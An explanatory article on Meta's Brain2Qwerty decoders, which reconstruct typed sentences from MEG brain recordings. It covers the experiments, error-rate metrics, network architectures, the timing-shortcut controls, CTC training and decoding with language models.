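# How Brain2Qwerty v2 combines MEG decoding with fine-tuned language models

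## Recording the brain during typing and scoring the decoded text

Brain2Qwerty v2 is a computer system that reconstructs typed sentences from recordings of the typist's brain activity. Meta's FAIR laboratory published it on 29 June 2026 with research institutions in France and the Basque Country. It uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the weak magnetic fields around the head and needs no surgery. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports an average word error rate of 39%, or about four wrong, missing or extra words for every ten words of the intended sentence. The best of the nine participants had a rate of 22%, according to The Decoder's news article on the paper, *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

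The long-term goal is to help people who cannot speak or move after a brain injury communicate again through a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain activity directly into text or commands. The most accurate interfaces use electrodes that surgeons implant in the head, so several groups are trying to decode brain activity from outside the skull. Much of this non-invasive work decodes speech that participants hear. Some of it tries to decode words that participants only say to themselves, with results that *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes as markedly worse. Brain2Qwerty's participants instead physically type, and according to The Decoder, the measurable activity comes mainly from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

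### What MEG picks up

Active neurons carry small electric currents, which produce magnetic fields. A single neuron's field is far too weak to detect from outside the head, but when many thousands of neighbouring neurons are active together, a sensor near the scalp can detect their combined field. The recording is a table with a row for each sensor and a column for each moment. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings with 306 rows for a contest in decoding heard words. A typing decoder has to tell from such a table whether a finger is going for one key or the key beside it.

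That difference is faint. The Earth's magnetic field, power lines and phones produce fields millions of times stronger than the brain's, according to Road to VR's *Meta's Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy*, so MEG scanners stand in magnetically shielded rooms. Shielding doesn't remove interference from the heartbeat, eye blinks, small head movements or brain activity unrelated to the task. Neuroscientists often average hundreds of repetitions of one movement so that this noise cancels out, but that doesn't work for decoding new sentences, because each keystroke happens only once.

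The equipment is also a constraint. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, the paper on version 1 of Brain2Qwerty, that the MEG system they used is not wearable. Smaller sensors that work at room temperature exist, but Road to VR notes that they also need a shielded environment. Encouragingly, The Decoder reports that version 2 performed nearly as well with half the sensors as with all of them.

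Researchers use MEG despite its drawbacks because it tracks brain activity at millisecond resolution. Mantegna and colleagues put its typical spatial precision at 5 to 10 millimetres. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also locates activity well, but it follows changes in blood oxygen, which take seconds. In *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) explain that every word within a window of several seconds affects the same fMRI image, so the images cannot separate one word from the next. Keystrokes are even harder to separate, because a practised typist presses several keys a second.

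Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp, is as fast as MEG and far cheaper. But the skull conducts electricity poorly and blurs the voltages before they reach the scalp, while magnetic fields pass through almost unchanged. Decoding accuracy can differ greatly between the two methods. In *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings*, Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2023) applied one decoding method to four datasets recorded from people listening to speech. The decoder had to identify which three-second segment a person had been hearing from a long list of candidates. Its first choice was correct 41% and 37% of the time on the two MEG datasets, and about 5% of the time on each of the two EEG datasets. The datasets came from different studies, however, so part of the gap may not be due to the sensors.

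Version 2 uses only MEG, but version 1 allows a closer comparison with EEG because its developers trained the same model on both signals with the same typing task. Levy and colleagues got 32% of characters wrong with MEG. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026), a paper on reading speech from the muscles of the face, lists 67% for EEG in its survey of earlier systems. Both error rates were slightly lower by the time the work appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) gives 29% for MEG, and The Decoder gives 65% for EEG.

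A shortage of recordings may explain some of EEG's poor results, so they don't prove that EEG has reached its limit. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* describes an experiment by Sato and colleagues (2024), who recorded one person reading aloud for 175 hours. Their decoder picked the right segment out of 512 candidates 48.5% of the time. When they cut the data to about three hours, which is typical of the field, accuracy fell to nearly the level of earlier EEG studies. The comparison with typing is loose, however, because reading aloud uses facial muscles, and scalp electrodes pick up muscle activity as well as brain activity.

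### The typing experiment

For version 2, Zhang and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a combined 22,000 sentences, or about 2,400 per person. If the ten hours include the time between sentences, each person typed one sentence about every fifteen seconds. The participants were healthy volunteers, and the sentences were in English, according to *Text Without Typing*, an article on the system from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

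According to The Decoder, in each trial the participant heard a sentence, paused briefly, and then typed it without seeing the text on a screen. The model uses only the signals recorded during typing.

Because the sentence finished playing before the participant typed, and no letters appeared on the screen, the decoder had to rely mostly on brain activity that controls the fingers, along with whatever the brain does to hold a sentence in memory and spell it out. If the sentence had still been playing, the decoder could have used the brain's response to the sound, and the listening experiments show how much MEG reveals about heard speech. Letters on the screen would have produced a visual response that the decoder could have used in the same way.

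Brain2Qwerty v2 has ten hours of recordings per person, about ten times as much as version 1. The longest MEG recording of a single person is roughly 80 hours, from one listener in LibriBrain100, the collection used in the contest that Mantegna and colleagues run. The two collections are close in total size, at about 90 and 100 hours, but LibriBrain100 has only about 40 minutes from each of its other 32 participants. Recording nine people for ten hours each is a compromise that gives a network a fair amount of data on each brain and some variety across brains. It provides little basis for predicting how a tenth person would do, and the 17-point gap between the best participant and the average suggests that results could vary a lot.

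Researchers measure a decoder's error rate on a test set of recordings kept out of training. When the decoder includes a language model, the test sentences must also be kept out of training. If one participant types a sentence in a training recording and another types the same sentence in a test recording, a system trained on everybody's data could recognise a few letters and fill in the rest from the training text. Its error rate would then fall without any improvement in decoding brain activity.

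In the facial-muscle data, Madishetty found that six of the 400 test sentences also occurred in the training text. Leaving them out raised the word error rate only from 18.53% to 18.75%. Madishetty also found that the language model never produced a correct sentence that was not among the candidates derived from the muscle signal. Version 2 pools nine people's recordings, so a demanding test would use sentences missing from the training data of all nine. A 39% error rate on that test would be much better evidence that the system can read new sentences than the same rate on sentences another participant had already typed.

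Outside groups could not recompute the 39% from the June release. In its announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), Meta promises the training code for both versions but the recordings only for version 1.

### Counting the errors

The two main scores are borrowed from speech recognition and work in the same way. To get the word error rate (WER), a program finds the smallest number of edits that turns the target sentence into the decoder's output. It then divides that number by the length of the target:

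WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the target. The character error rate (CER) has the same formula with characters in place of words, and spaces count as characters.

If the target is "the boat left early" and the output is "the goat left", one of the four words is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 2/4, or 50%. The target has 19 characters, including three spaces. The output has one wrong letter and is missing six characters, the word "early" and the space before it. That makes seven edits, so the CER is 7/19, or about 37%.

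The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that an error rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. If the target is "stop" and the output is "please stop now", the WER is 200%, even though the output includes the correct word. Meta prefers to report "word accuracy", which is 100% minus the WER and was 61% on average and 78% for the best participant. This is close to the share of words the system got right, but insertions also lower it, and it becomes negative when the WER exceeds 100%.

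Meta compares the 61% with 8% for "other non-invasive methods". The 8% very likely comes from the fMRI-based study that The Decoder cites for comparison, which had word error rates of 92 to 94%. If so, the comparison favors Meta, because its participants typed in a fast scanner while those in the fMRI study took in language in a slow one. Much of the gap would come from these differences in task and scanner, regardless of how good the decoder is.

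WER and CER can also rank two outputs differently, and neither measures meaning. If "the boat left early" is decoded as "the goat left early", one of four words and one of 19 characters are wrong, so the WER is 25% and the CER is 5%. If it is decoded as "the ship left early", the WER is still 25%, but the CER rises to 21% because all four letters of "boat" are wrong. Most people would prefer the second output. For this reason, the version 2 paper also uses a semantic error rate, which The Decoder describes as a measure of how far the meaning drifts from the target sentence.

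The final version 2 output has a CER of 31% and a WER of 39%. If each character independently had a 31% chance of being wrong, a four-letter word would be fully correct only about 23% of the time (0.69⁴), and the WER would be around 77%. Since the actual WER is much lower, the mistakes must be clustered, with many words entirely right and others badly wrong, and some sentences and participants much worse than the rest.

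An average WER therefore describes few individual sentences well. For the best participant, The Decoder reports that 28% of sentences were perfect and 47% had at most one wrong word. The paper's abstract rounds the second figure to "half of the sentences", and Meta's announcement overstates it as "more than half".

### From signals to sentences

The decoder consists of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network represents a letter, a word or a stretch of brain signal as an embedding, a list of numbers that training has arranged so that similar things have similar lists. The embedding of "boat" should be close to that of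 "ship" and far from that of "early".

A language model estimates which words or characters are likely to come next in a text. Large language models are neural networks trained on enormous collections of writing, and they generate text by making one prediction after another. After "the boat left", a language model gives "early" a much higher probability than "purple". Such predictions can help it repair a damaged sentence, but they can also lead it to produce a fluent sentence that nobody typed. Developers can fine-tune a trained language model for a particular task by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

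*Text Without Typing* describes the three stages of version 2. First, an encoder turns the MEG signal into a sequence of characters and an embedding for each. A second network, the aligner, uses the spaces the encoder predicted to group the character embeddings into words, then averages each group into a word embedding comparable to those inside the language model. Finally, Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, writes the sentence from both the characters and the word embeddings. The researchers fine-tuned it for this task.

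## How the first version decoded one keystroke at a time

Version 1 of Brain2Qwerty also had three stages, but unlike version 2, it relied on the exact time of every keystroke. The keyboard logged each key press, and a program extracted the half-second of brain recording around it. The system decoded a sentence by assigning one character to each of these pieces.

### Thirty-five typists and 128 sentences

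The researchers recruited 35 native Spanish speakers in San Sebastián, according to *DECOMEG*, the public release of the recordings. All were right-handed and could type with at least 80% accuracy. Twenty did MEG sessions and twenty did EEG sessions, with five people doing both. Dolan reports that metal interference spoiled one MEG recording, so the MEG results come from 19 people. Each contributed about an hour of data.

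In each trial, a sentence of five to eight words appeared on a screen, one word at a time. After a 1.5-second pause, the participant typed it from memory, without accents and without correcting mistakes. As in version 2, the typed letters did not appear on the screen. Instead, a small square in the centre turned slightly with every keystroke, giving participants a fixed point to look at. Without it, their eyes might have moved from left to right as if reading, and the decoder could have picked up those movements. The keyboard had silver springs because the parts of an ordinary one would have disturbed the scanner.

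Participants typed about 5,100 sentences in the MEG scanner and 4,000 with EEG, all drawn from just 128 distinct sentences. According to *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, the 2025 preprint on version 1, the researchers set aside 10% of the distinct sentences for testing and never split similar sentences between training and testing. The system therefore could not have learned a test sentence from another participant's training data.

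Ten percent of 128 is only about 13 sentences, so the average scores come from a very small sample of Spanish. The sentences also resemble one another. Most of those printed in the preprint have the order article, noun, verb, article, noun, as in "el beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). A network could learn that pattern from the training sentences and use it on the test sentences.

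### From half a second of signal to a letter

Each window ran from 200 milliseconds before a key press to 300 milliseconds after it. The researchers first filtered out fluctuations faster than 20 cycles per second and reduced the recording to 50 measurements per second. Each window of MEG data then held 7,650 numbers, one for each of 306 sensors at each of 25 moments. They subtracted each sensor's average over the 200 milliseconds before the press from all its values in the window, so that slow drifts in the signal would not look like differences between keys.

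In a simple test, little of this signal identified the key. The researchers trained a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the sensor values, on each moment separately. It could tell left-hand from right-hand key presses 74% of the time with MEG and 64% with EEG. It identified the exact character 22% of the time with MEG and 16% with EEG. Always guessing the most common character would have been right 14% of the time. Accuracy peaked about 40 milliseconds after the key press, so some of the useful signal may be the brain's response to the finger's movement, which a paralysed person would not produce.

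Version 1's first stage, the convolutional module, did much better by using the whole window. It processed each window in four steps:

1. Spatial attention combined the 306 sensors into a new set of channels, with weights that depended on where each sensor sat around the head.
2. A subject-specific layer remixed these channels with a separate set of weights for each participant. Brains differ in shape and heads sit differently in the scanner, so the same finger movement produces a different pattern across the sensors in each person. The participants shared all the other weights, which allowed the network to learn from everyone's data.
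3. Eight blocks of convolution looked for patterns in time. A convolution applies the same small filter at every moment, so it can detect a brief rise or fall wherever it occurs in the window.
4. An attention layer summarised the 25 moments as one list of 2,048 numbers, giving more weight to the most informative moments.

The second stage was a transformer, a network that can use every item in a sequence to interpret every other item. It took the lists for all the keystrokes in a sentence and revised each one using the others. If the signal for one key was ambiguous between R and T, clearer letters on either side could resolve the ambiguity. The transformer then produced, for each keystroke, a probability for each of 29 classes: the 26 letters, the space, any digit, and any other character.

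The two networks have about 400 million weights in total, and the researchers trained them together to predict the key that the participant should have pressed, even when the participant pressed a different one. This may help explain why version 1 produced "el beneficio supera los riesgos" when a participant typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis". The preprint attributes the correction to the language model. But every wrong letter is the key immediately to the left of the correct one, which suggests that the participant's right hand had shifted by one key. The fingers would then have made nearly the usual movements for the intended sentence, and the first two stages may have recovered much of that sentence from the brain signal.

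### Correcting letters with an n-gram model

The third stage was an n-gram model, a far simpler language model than the one in version 2. An n-gram model stores counts of how often short sequences occur in a collection of text. Version 1 used sequences of up to nine characters from the Spanish Wikipedia. The model uses these counts to estimate the probability of each possible next character, given the preceding ones. It does not represent meaning and cannot use anything outside its short span.

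The decoder added the two sources of evidence together:

score of a character = log P(network) + α × log P(n-gram)

P(network) is the transformer's probability for the character, and P(n-gram) is the language model's probability for it given the characters chosen so far. The weight α determines how much the language model counts. The researchers tried a range of values and settled on 5. The preprint's formula has no logarithm in front of the n-gram term, but summing log probabilities is the usual method, and the software library the researchers used returns log probabilities.

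Because each choice affects the characters that follow, the decoder used a beam search. At each step, it kept the 30 best partial sentences and extended all of them, rather than choosing only the best letter.

One of the preprint's examples shows such a correction. The target was "las teorias reducen los numeros" ("the theories reduce the numbers"), and the transformer's output included "redicen" for "reducen", with I in place of its keyboard neighbour U. The invented probabilities below show how the n-gram model could have fixed the letter. The network gives I a probability of 0.60 and U 0.30, then gives the next letter, C, 0.90 in both cases. Logarithms are to base 10.

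| Candidate | Network's probability for I or U | N-gram probability for I or U | Score so far | N-gram probability for C | Score after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| redi… | 0.60 | 0.25 | −3.23 | 0.02 | −11.77 |
| redu… | 0.30 | 0.20 | −4.02 | 0.80 | −4.55 |

After the fourth letter, the wrong candidate, "redi", is ahead of the correct one, "redu", because both the network and the n-gram model give I a higher probability than U. But C follows "redu" in many Spanish words and "redi" in few, so the correct candidate scores much higher once the decoder reaches the C. Without beam search, the decoder would already have discarded "redu".

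For the rest of that sentence, the convolutional module alone produced "las tangpas re udnndl slindiis", which is hardly recognisable. With the transformer, the output became "las geoolas redicen los numeios", with five wrong letters out of 31 characters. The n-gram model corrected all five.

When the brain signal is poor, the same mechanism produces real words that the participant never typed. From one EEG recording of "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos", the decoder output "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos", which has nearly all of the short function words right but none of the nouns.

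### How accurate it was

With MEG, the best participant had far fewer errors than the average, both in the preprint and in the published figures that Dolan reports.

| Character error rate | Preprint (2025) | Published paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, average | 32% | 29% |
| EEG, average | 67% | 65% |
| MEG, best participant | 19% | 18% |

The choice of scanner mattered more than the differences between people. In the preprint, the worst MEG participant had an error rate of 45%, while the best EEG participant had 61%.

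The researchers also trained EEGNet, a compact neural network often used as a baseline for brain-computer interfaces. With MEG, version 1's error rate was 2.25 times lower than EEGNet's in the preprint and 2.5 times lower in the published paper, according to InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026), an article on version 2 that mixes in results from version 1. Both ratios imply that EEGNet got about 72% of characters wrong. The gap was much smaller with EEG, which suggests that a better network helps more when the signal carries more information. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives EEG error rates of 78% for EEGNet and 67% for version 1.

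The comparison is somewhat unfair to EEGNet. Like version 1, it was trained on all participants at once, but it had no subject-specific layer, which may have hurt its performance, according to the preprint. EEGNet also lacked version 1's language model, but version 1's convolutional module alone still beat it, so the advantage did not come entirely from sentence context.

With MEG, the convolutional module alone had a 52% error rate on correctly typed characters, which made up about 96% of the total. Adding the transformer reduced the rate to 38%. The complete system, which also included the n-gram model, had a 32% error rate. That figure covers all characters, so it is not strictly comparable, but it suggests that the n-gram model removed fewer errors than the transformer did.

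Some of the transformer's gain may come from learning the vocabulary and sentence patterns of the experiment. Without the n-gram model, the error rate was 68% on words that were not in the training sentences, but only 17% on articles and other determiners, which are short and very common. The unfamiliar words also tended to be rare, though, according to the preprint. Either way, version 1 would probably have done worse on ordinary writing than its average on these simple sentences suggests.

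The system's wrong letters tended to be close to the correct ones on the keyboard. When the researchers sorted the convolutional module's internal representations into two groups by similarity, the groups matched the left-hand and right-hand keys exactly. Both findings fit a decoder that mainly picks up finger movements. A decoder that relied on the sounds or meanings of words probably wouldn't confuse neighbouring keys.

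### What the keystroke times contributed

Known keystroke times made the task easier because they gave the decoder the number of characters. For the 31 keystrokes of "las teorias reducen los numeros", it made exactly 31 predictions, so it could not miss a key press or add an extra one. The n-gram model could replace characters but not change how many there were.

The keystroke times also marked where each character occurred in the recording. The key press always fell 200 milliseconds into the window, so the related brain activity appeared at about the same place in every training example. In a continuous recording, a decoder has to find that activity among everything else the brain is doing and separate keystrokes whose signals overlap.

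Version 1 still had some of this overlap, because its half-second windows usually included activity from neighbouring keystrokes. The preprint gives an average typing speed of 152 characters per minute, or one keystroke about every 400 milliseconds. It also gives an average of 5.7 seconds per sentence, which would mean a keystroke every 150 milliseconds for sentences of about 38 characters. The two figures do not agree, but both intervals are shorter than the window.

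A more serious concern was that the overlap might have let the network predict letters partly from typing rhythm instead of brain activity. Two overlapping windows contain some of the same measurements, shifted by the time between the two key presses, so a network given both windows can infer that interval. Because people type some combinations of letters faster than others, the interval can help identify the letters.

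This problem badly affected a related system, the word decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues, which uses three-second windows cut at the start of each heard word. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) replaced the MEG recording with an artificial signal made of random pulses and cut windows from it at the true word times. The decoder's accuracy barely changed, from 22.3% with real MEG to 22.0% with the artificial signal. The spacing of the windows revealed how long each word lasted, which was enough to narrow down the word.

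Jayalath and Parker Jones then ran the same control on version 1 of Brain2Qwerty and got a very different result. On the test set, accuracy fell from 34.9% with real MEG to 6.8% with synthetic signals. On the validation set, which researchers use to make choices during development, it fell from 37.0% to 6.5%. These figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each of the 29 classes so that a rare letter counts as much as a common one. Guessing would score 1/29, or 3.45%. The rhythm of typing therefore carries a little information about the letters, but far too little to explain version 1's performance.

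The control does not measure how much the decoder benefited from knowing the number and timing of the keystrokes, because the synthetic windows were also in the right places but contained no brain activity. Measuring that benefit would require running otherwise identical decoders on the same real recordings with and without the keystroke times.

The people this research is meant to help cannot move to press keys, so there is no log of keystroke times from which to cut the windows. The preprint lists this dependence on keystroke times among the obstacles to clinical use. Version 2 removes it from the decoding step with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that needs the order of the characters but not their times.

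## Reading characters without keystroke times

One way to do without the keyboard log would be to train a detector to find each key press in the recording, then classify the half-second around it as version 1 did. Such detectors do badly on MEG and EEG. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) reports that, in recordings of people listening to speech, typical networks found only 61% of word onsets and raised a false alarm at 57% of the points where no word began. Key presses may be easier to find than heard words because each one involves a distinct movement. But every missed press would still remove a character from the output, and every false alarm would add one, however well the classifier worked.

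Version 2's encoder converts a continuous stretch of recording from the typing period into characters. A single network learns both when the keystrokes occurred and which keys they were, without a separate detector. Meta describes this as decoding "directly from raw brain signals", in contrast to "hand-crafted pipelines" for detecting events.

### From sensor readings to frames

According to *Text Without Typing*, the encoder is a convolutional network followed by a conformer, which combines convolution with self-attention. Madishetty says the encoder is trained with CTC.

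As in version 1, convolutional layers can pick out brief patterns in the signal. They can also shorten the sequence by summarising several measurements at once. The conformer then works on frames, each a list of numbers describing a short stretch of the recording.

The signals Meta calls "raw" may still have been cleaned in ways that don't identify when a word or keystroke occurs. For example, Jayalath and Parker Jones prepare MEG for their own word decoder by keeping only fluctuations between 0.1 and 40 cycles per second, reducing the recording to 50 measurements per second, rescaling each sensor's signal and clipping extreme values.

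The encoder also has to handle differences between people. Version 1 gave each participant a separate layer of weights. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) used the same idea for differences between recording sessions. They decoded attempted speech from electrodes in the brain of one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. His signals drifted over 45 sessions in 20 months, so each session got its own 512-by-512 table of weights in front of the shared network. Each table initially left the signals unchanged, and training then adjusted it. The benefit was small, as removing the tables raised the character error rate from 23.8% to 24.3%. Signals probably vary more between nine participants than between one man's sessions.

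Zhang and colleagues trained version 2 on all nine participants together. *Text Without Typing* reports a median word error rate of 47.8% for this method, compared with 66.5% for systems trained on one person's recordings. The 47.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the finished system's average of 39%, so it probably describes an earlier stage, such as the encoder alone. Either way, what the system learns from one person's recordings helps it decode another's.

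### Inside the conformer

Speech-recognition researchers introduced the conformer in 2020 because speech has structure at two scales. A consonant lasts a fraction of a second, but the words around it help identify it. Typing also has structure at these two scales, in the brief pattern of a key press and the sentence around it.

The system built by Khanday and colleagues shows what such a network looks like in practice. Their recordings arrive in steps of 20 milliseconds. Each frame covers 14 steps, or 280 milliseconds, and a new frame starts every 80 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap. The network represents each frame as a list of 512 numbers and passes the whole sequence through six conformer blocks. Each block revises the frames in four steps, adding the result of each step to what was there before:

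1. A small feed-forward network processes every frame separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, shrinks them back to 512 and adds half of the result to the frame.
2. Self-attention lets every frame draw on every other frame in the sentence, however far apart they are.
3. A convolution combines each frame with its neighbours, using a filter 31 frames wide. At this frame rate, that is about two and a half seconds.
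4. A second feed-forward network repeats the first step with different weights, and the block then rescales the numbers to keep them in a stable range.

Self-attention works by computing how relevant frame j is to frame i:

w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the two frames. The better the lists match, the larger the weight. Dividing by the sum over all frames m makes the weights for frame i add up to 1, and the network uses them to take a weighted average of information from the whole sentence. Khanday and colleagues run eight of these comparisons in parallel in each block, so that they can pick up different relationships.

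Other groups adopted conformers at about the same time for quite different signals. Madishetty used one to decode speech from facial muscles. The conformer replaced an encoder that could only use earlier frames, and the word error rate fell from 40.6% to 26.1%. Because the conformer could also use later frames, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from its design and how much from using the whole sentence.

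Khanday and colleagues' conformer had an error rate of 23.8%, against 30.0% for the benchmark's baseline, an older type of network that processes frames in order. They chose the best version of their model using the same sentences on which they report the result, which makes the error rate look slightly better than it should. Training mattered at least as much as the model's design. They distorted the training recordings at random, for instance by adding noise, stretching time or erasing short segments. Without these distortions, the same conformer got 39.6% of characters wrong, far more than the baseline.

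*MEGConformer* (de Zuazo, Saratxaga and Navas, 2026) adapts a compact conformer to detect speech and identify phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, from MEG. According to the researchers' laboratory, Aholab, the system won the standard phoneme track of an international competition. But Jayalath and Parker Jones note that the competition averaged 100 recordings of each phoneme to reduce noise. A typing decoder gets only one recording of each keystroke.

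These results make the conformer a reasonable choice for version 2, but they don't show how much of its accuracy comes from that choice.

### Learning from the text alone

After the last block, the network has to produce text from the frames. The training data pair each recording with its sentence but don't specify which frames belong to which letter. Graves and colleagues (2006) introduced CTC for this situation in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*.

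For every frame, the network assigns a probability to each character and to one extra symbol, the blank (`_`), which means that the frame adds no character. A path is a choice of one symbol for every frame. To convert a path to text, CTC merges each run of identical symbols into one and then removes the blanks. For example, the path `tt_oo` becomes `t_o` and then `to`.

If the target is "to" and the recording has three frames, exactly five paths produce it: `tto`, `too`, `_to`, `t_o` and `to_`. In the first, T takes up two frames. In the fourth, nothing happens between the letters. CTC doesn't pick one of them as correct. It adds up their probabilities:

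P(target | recording) = Σ p₁(s₁) × p₂(s₂) × … × p_T(s_T)

loss = −log P(target | recording)

The sum runs over all paths that reduce to the target. T is the number of frames, and pₜ(sₜ) is the probability the network assigns to the path's symbol at frame t. The loss is zero if the total probability of these paths is 1, and it grows as the total shrinks.

Suppose that partway through training the network gives these invented probabilities, with all other characters at zero:

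| Frame | T | O | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The five valid paths then have the following probabilities:

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `tto` | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.090 |
| `too` | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.090 |
| `_to` | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.045 |
| `t_o` | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.120 |
| `to_` | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.072 |
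| Total | | 0.417 |

The loss is −ln 0.417, or about 0.87. Training reduces it by moving each symbol's probability in a frame towards that symbol's share of the valid paths' total probability. Paths with T in frame 1 account for 0.372 of the 0.417, or 89%, so training raises the probability of T there from its current 60%. In frame 3, O has an 83% share and a current probability of 50%, so training raises that too. The probability in frame 2 stays spread out because no symbol dominates the valid paths there. Over thousands of sentences, the network learns which signal patterns go with which letters, although nobody has marked where any letter occurs.

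There are usually too many paths to list. The 19 characters of "the boat left early" can be spread over 100 frames in more than 10³¹ ways. *Reinterpreting CTC training as iterative fitting* (2019) describes the standard shortcut. A program writes out the target with a blank before, after and between its characters, which makes 39 positions for this sentence. For each frame, it then computes the total probability of all partial paths that have reached each position. A path can stay where it is, move to the next position, or skip the blank between two different characters. Each total therefore depends on at most three totals from the previous frame, so the program computes about 3,900 small sums instead of listing every path.

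A path must include a blank between two identical letters, because they would otherwise merge. For the target "too", the path `too` fails because its two Os merge and the output is "to". The shortest valid path is `to_o`, so the word needs at least four frames. CTC must also merge repeated letters before it removes blanks. In the reverse order, `to_o` would also become "to", and no path could spell a double letter.

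To type a double letter, a typist usually presses the same key twice with the same finger. The encoder has to detect a short gap between two nearly identical patterns, and its frames must be close enough together to fit a blank between the two letters. If someone types a character every 150 milliseconds, frames 80 milliseconds apart give fewer than two frames per character.

### Choosing the output

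After training, the simplest way to get text is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol in each frame and applies the two-step rule. In the example above, these symbols are T, blank and O, which give "to".

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely text when several less likely paths lead to it. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the network gives the blank (`_`) a probability of 0.6 and `t` a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the blank twice and outputs nothing, which has a probability of 0.36. But `tt`, `t_` and `_t` all reduce to "t", and their probabilities add up to 0.64.

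Networks trained with CTC tend to favour the blank, which is a problem in practice. Madishetty found that the blank's probability peaked at about 0.92 in the earlier facial-muscle encoder. Penalising the blank during decoding cut the word error rate on 200 development sentences from 77.6% to 60.6% without further training. Khanday and colleagues instead added a loss term that discourages overconfident predictions.

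Beam search, which version 1 also used, is slower but evaluates more possibilities. With CTC, it adds the probabilities of paths that lead to the same partial text, so it would find "t" in the two-frame example. These texts can differ in length, unlike version 1's candidates, so the search also has to estimate how many characters the person typed.

Keeping more candidates can greatly improve accuracy when a decoder uses a language model. Jayalath and Parker Jones varied the number of candidates in a decoder that uses a large language model to help choose whole words. The word error rate was 67.7% with one candidate, 37.9% with 25 and 36.6% with 50, and hardly changed beyond that. Their decoder had a vocabulary of 92 words and was given the number of words in each sentence, so the gain could be quite different for characters.

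### What version 2 still needs to know

Version 2 decodes a new sentence from a continuous recording of the typing period, without needing keystroke markers or the number of characters. The experiment still determines which part of the recording is the typing period, and a person who cannot press keys would need another way to mark it.

Finding sentences automatically may be hard. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* reports that detectors found only 51% of sentence onsets in recordings of listeners. Even using simulated detectors with 90% recall and specificity, more than 80% of phonemes were decoded incorrectly. Typing might give a clearer starting signal than listening, and a user could also start and stop the decoder deliberately.

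Decoding continuous recordings is harder than classifying aligned windows, partly because the training examples contain less information. The network gets one string of characters for several seconds of recording, rather than a label for every keystroke, and must learn the alignment itself. Early in training, when its predictions are close to random, the loss indicates little about where each letter belongs. Unlike version 1, version 2 can also miss a keystroke or read one as two.

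One advantage of not cutting the recording at the keystrokes is that the overlap between windows cannot reveal the typing rhythm. Any information about that rhythm that the encoder uses must come from the recorded signal.

According to The Decoder, the researchers say this harder task only works because they had ten times more recordings per person and far more varied sentences than in version 1. The encoder's results fit the first part of that explanation. *Text Without Typing* reports that the encoder's character error rate is roughly 50% with 20 hours of training data, about as much MEG as version 1 had in total. Variety plausibly matters too, because a network that sees whole sentences could learn to recognise 128 of them from a few clear letters, and training would then do little to teach it the other letters. But the amount of data and the variety of sentences increased together, so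 it's unclear how much each contributed.

### How character errors become word errors

Without a language model, the encoder gets 28% of characters and 55% of words wrong, according to The Decoder. Its character error rate is slightly lower than the 29% published for version 1, even though version 1 had exact keystroke times and an n-gram model. The two systems had different participants, languages and amounts of training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better.

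The word error rate is much higher than the character error rate because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. If character errors were independent, only 19% of five-letter words would be fully correct (0.72⁵). Shorter words would be correct more often, but the share across an ordinary mix of English words would still be well below the 45% or more that the encoder got right. The encoder's errors must therefore cluster, as they do in the finished system's output.

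An example shows how strong the clustering might be. Suppose all words have five letters, and the encoder gets 7% of characters wrong in 65% of the text and 67% wrong in the other 35%. The average character error rate is then 28%, and about 55% of words contain an error. Nearly all the correct words come from the better part of the text, where about 70% of words are right, compared with less than 0.5% in the worse part.

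The two averages don't show whether the bad stretches come from particular participants, sentences or words, but related decoders have all-or-nothing results too. Madishetty describes most sentences from the facial-muscle system as clean and a minority as badly mangled. In Khanday and colleagues' work, the average character error rate rose from about 10% in early sessions to 40–45% in later ones, probably because the electrode signals got worse.

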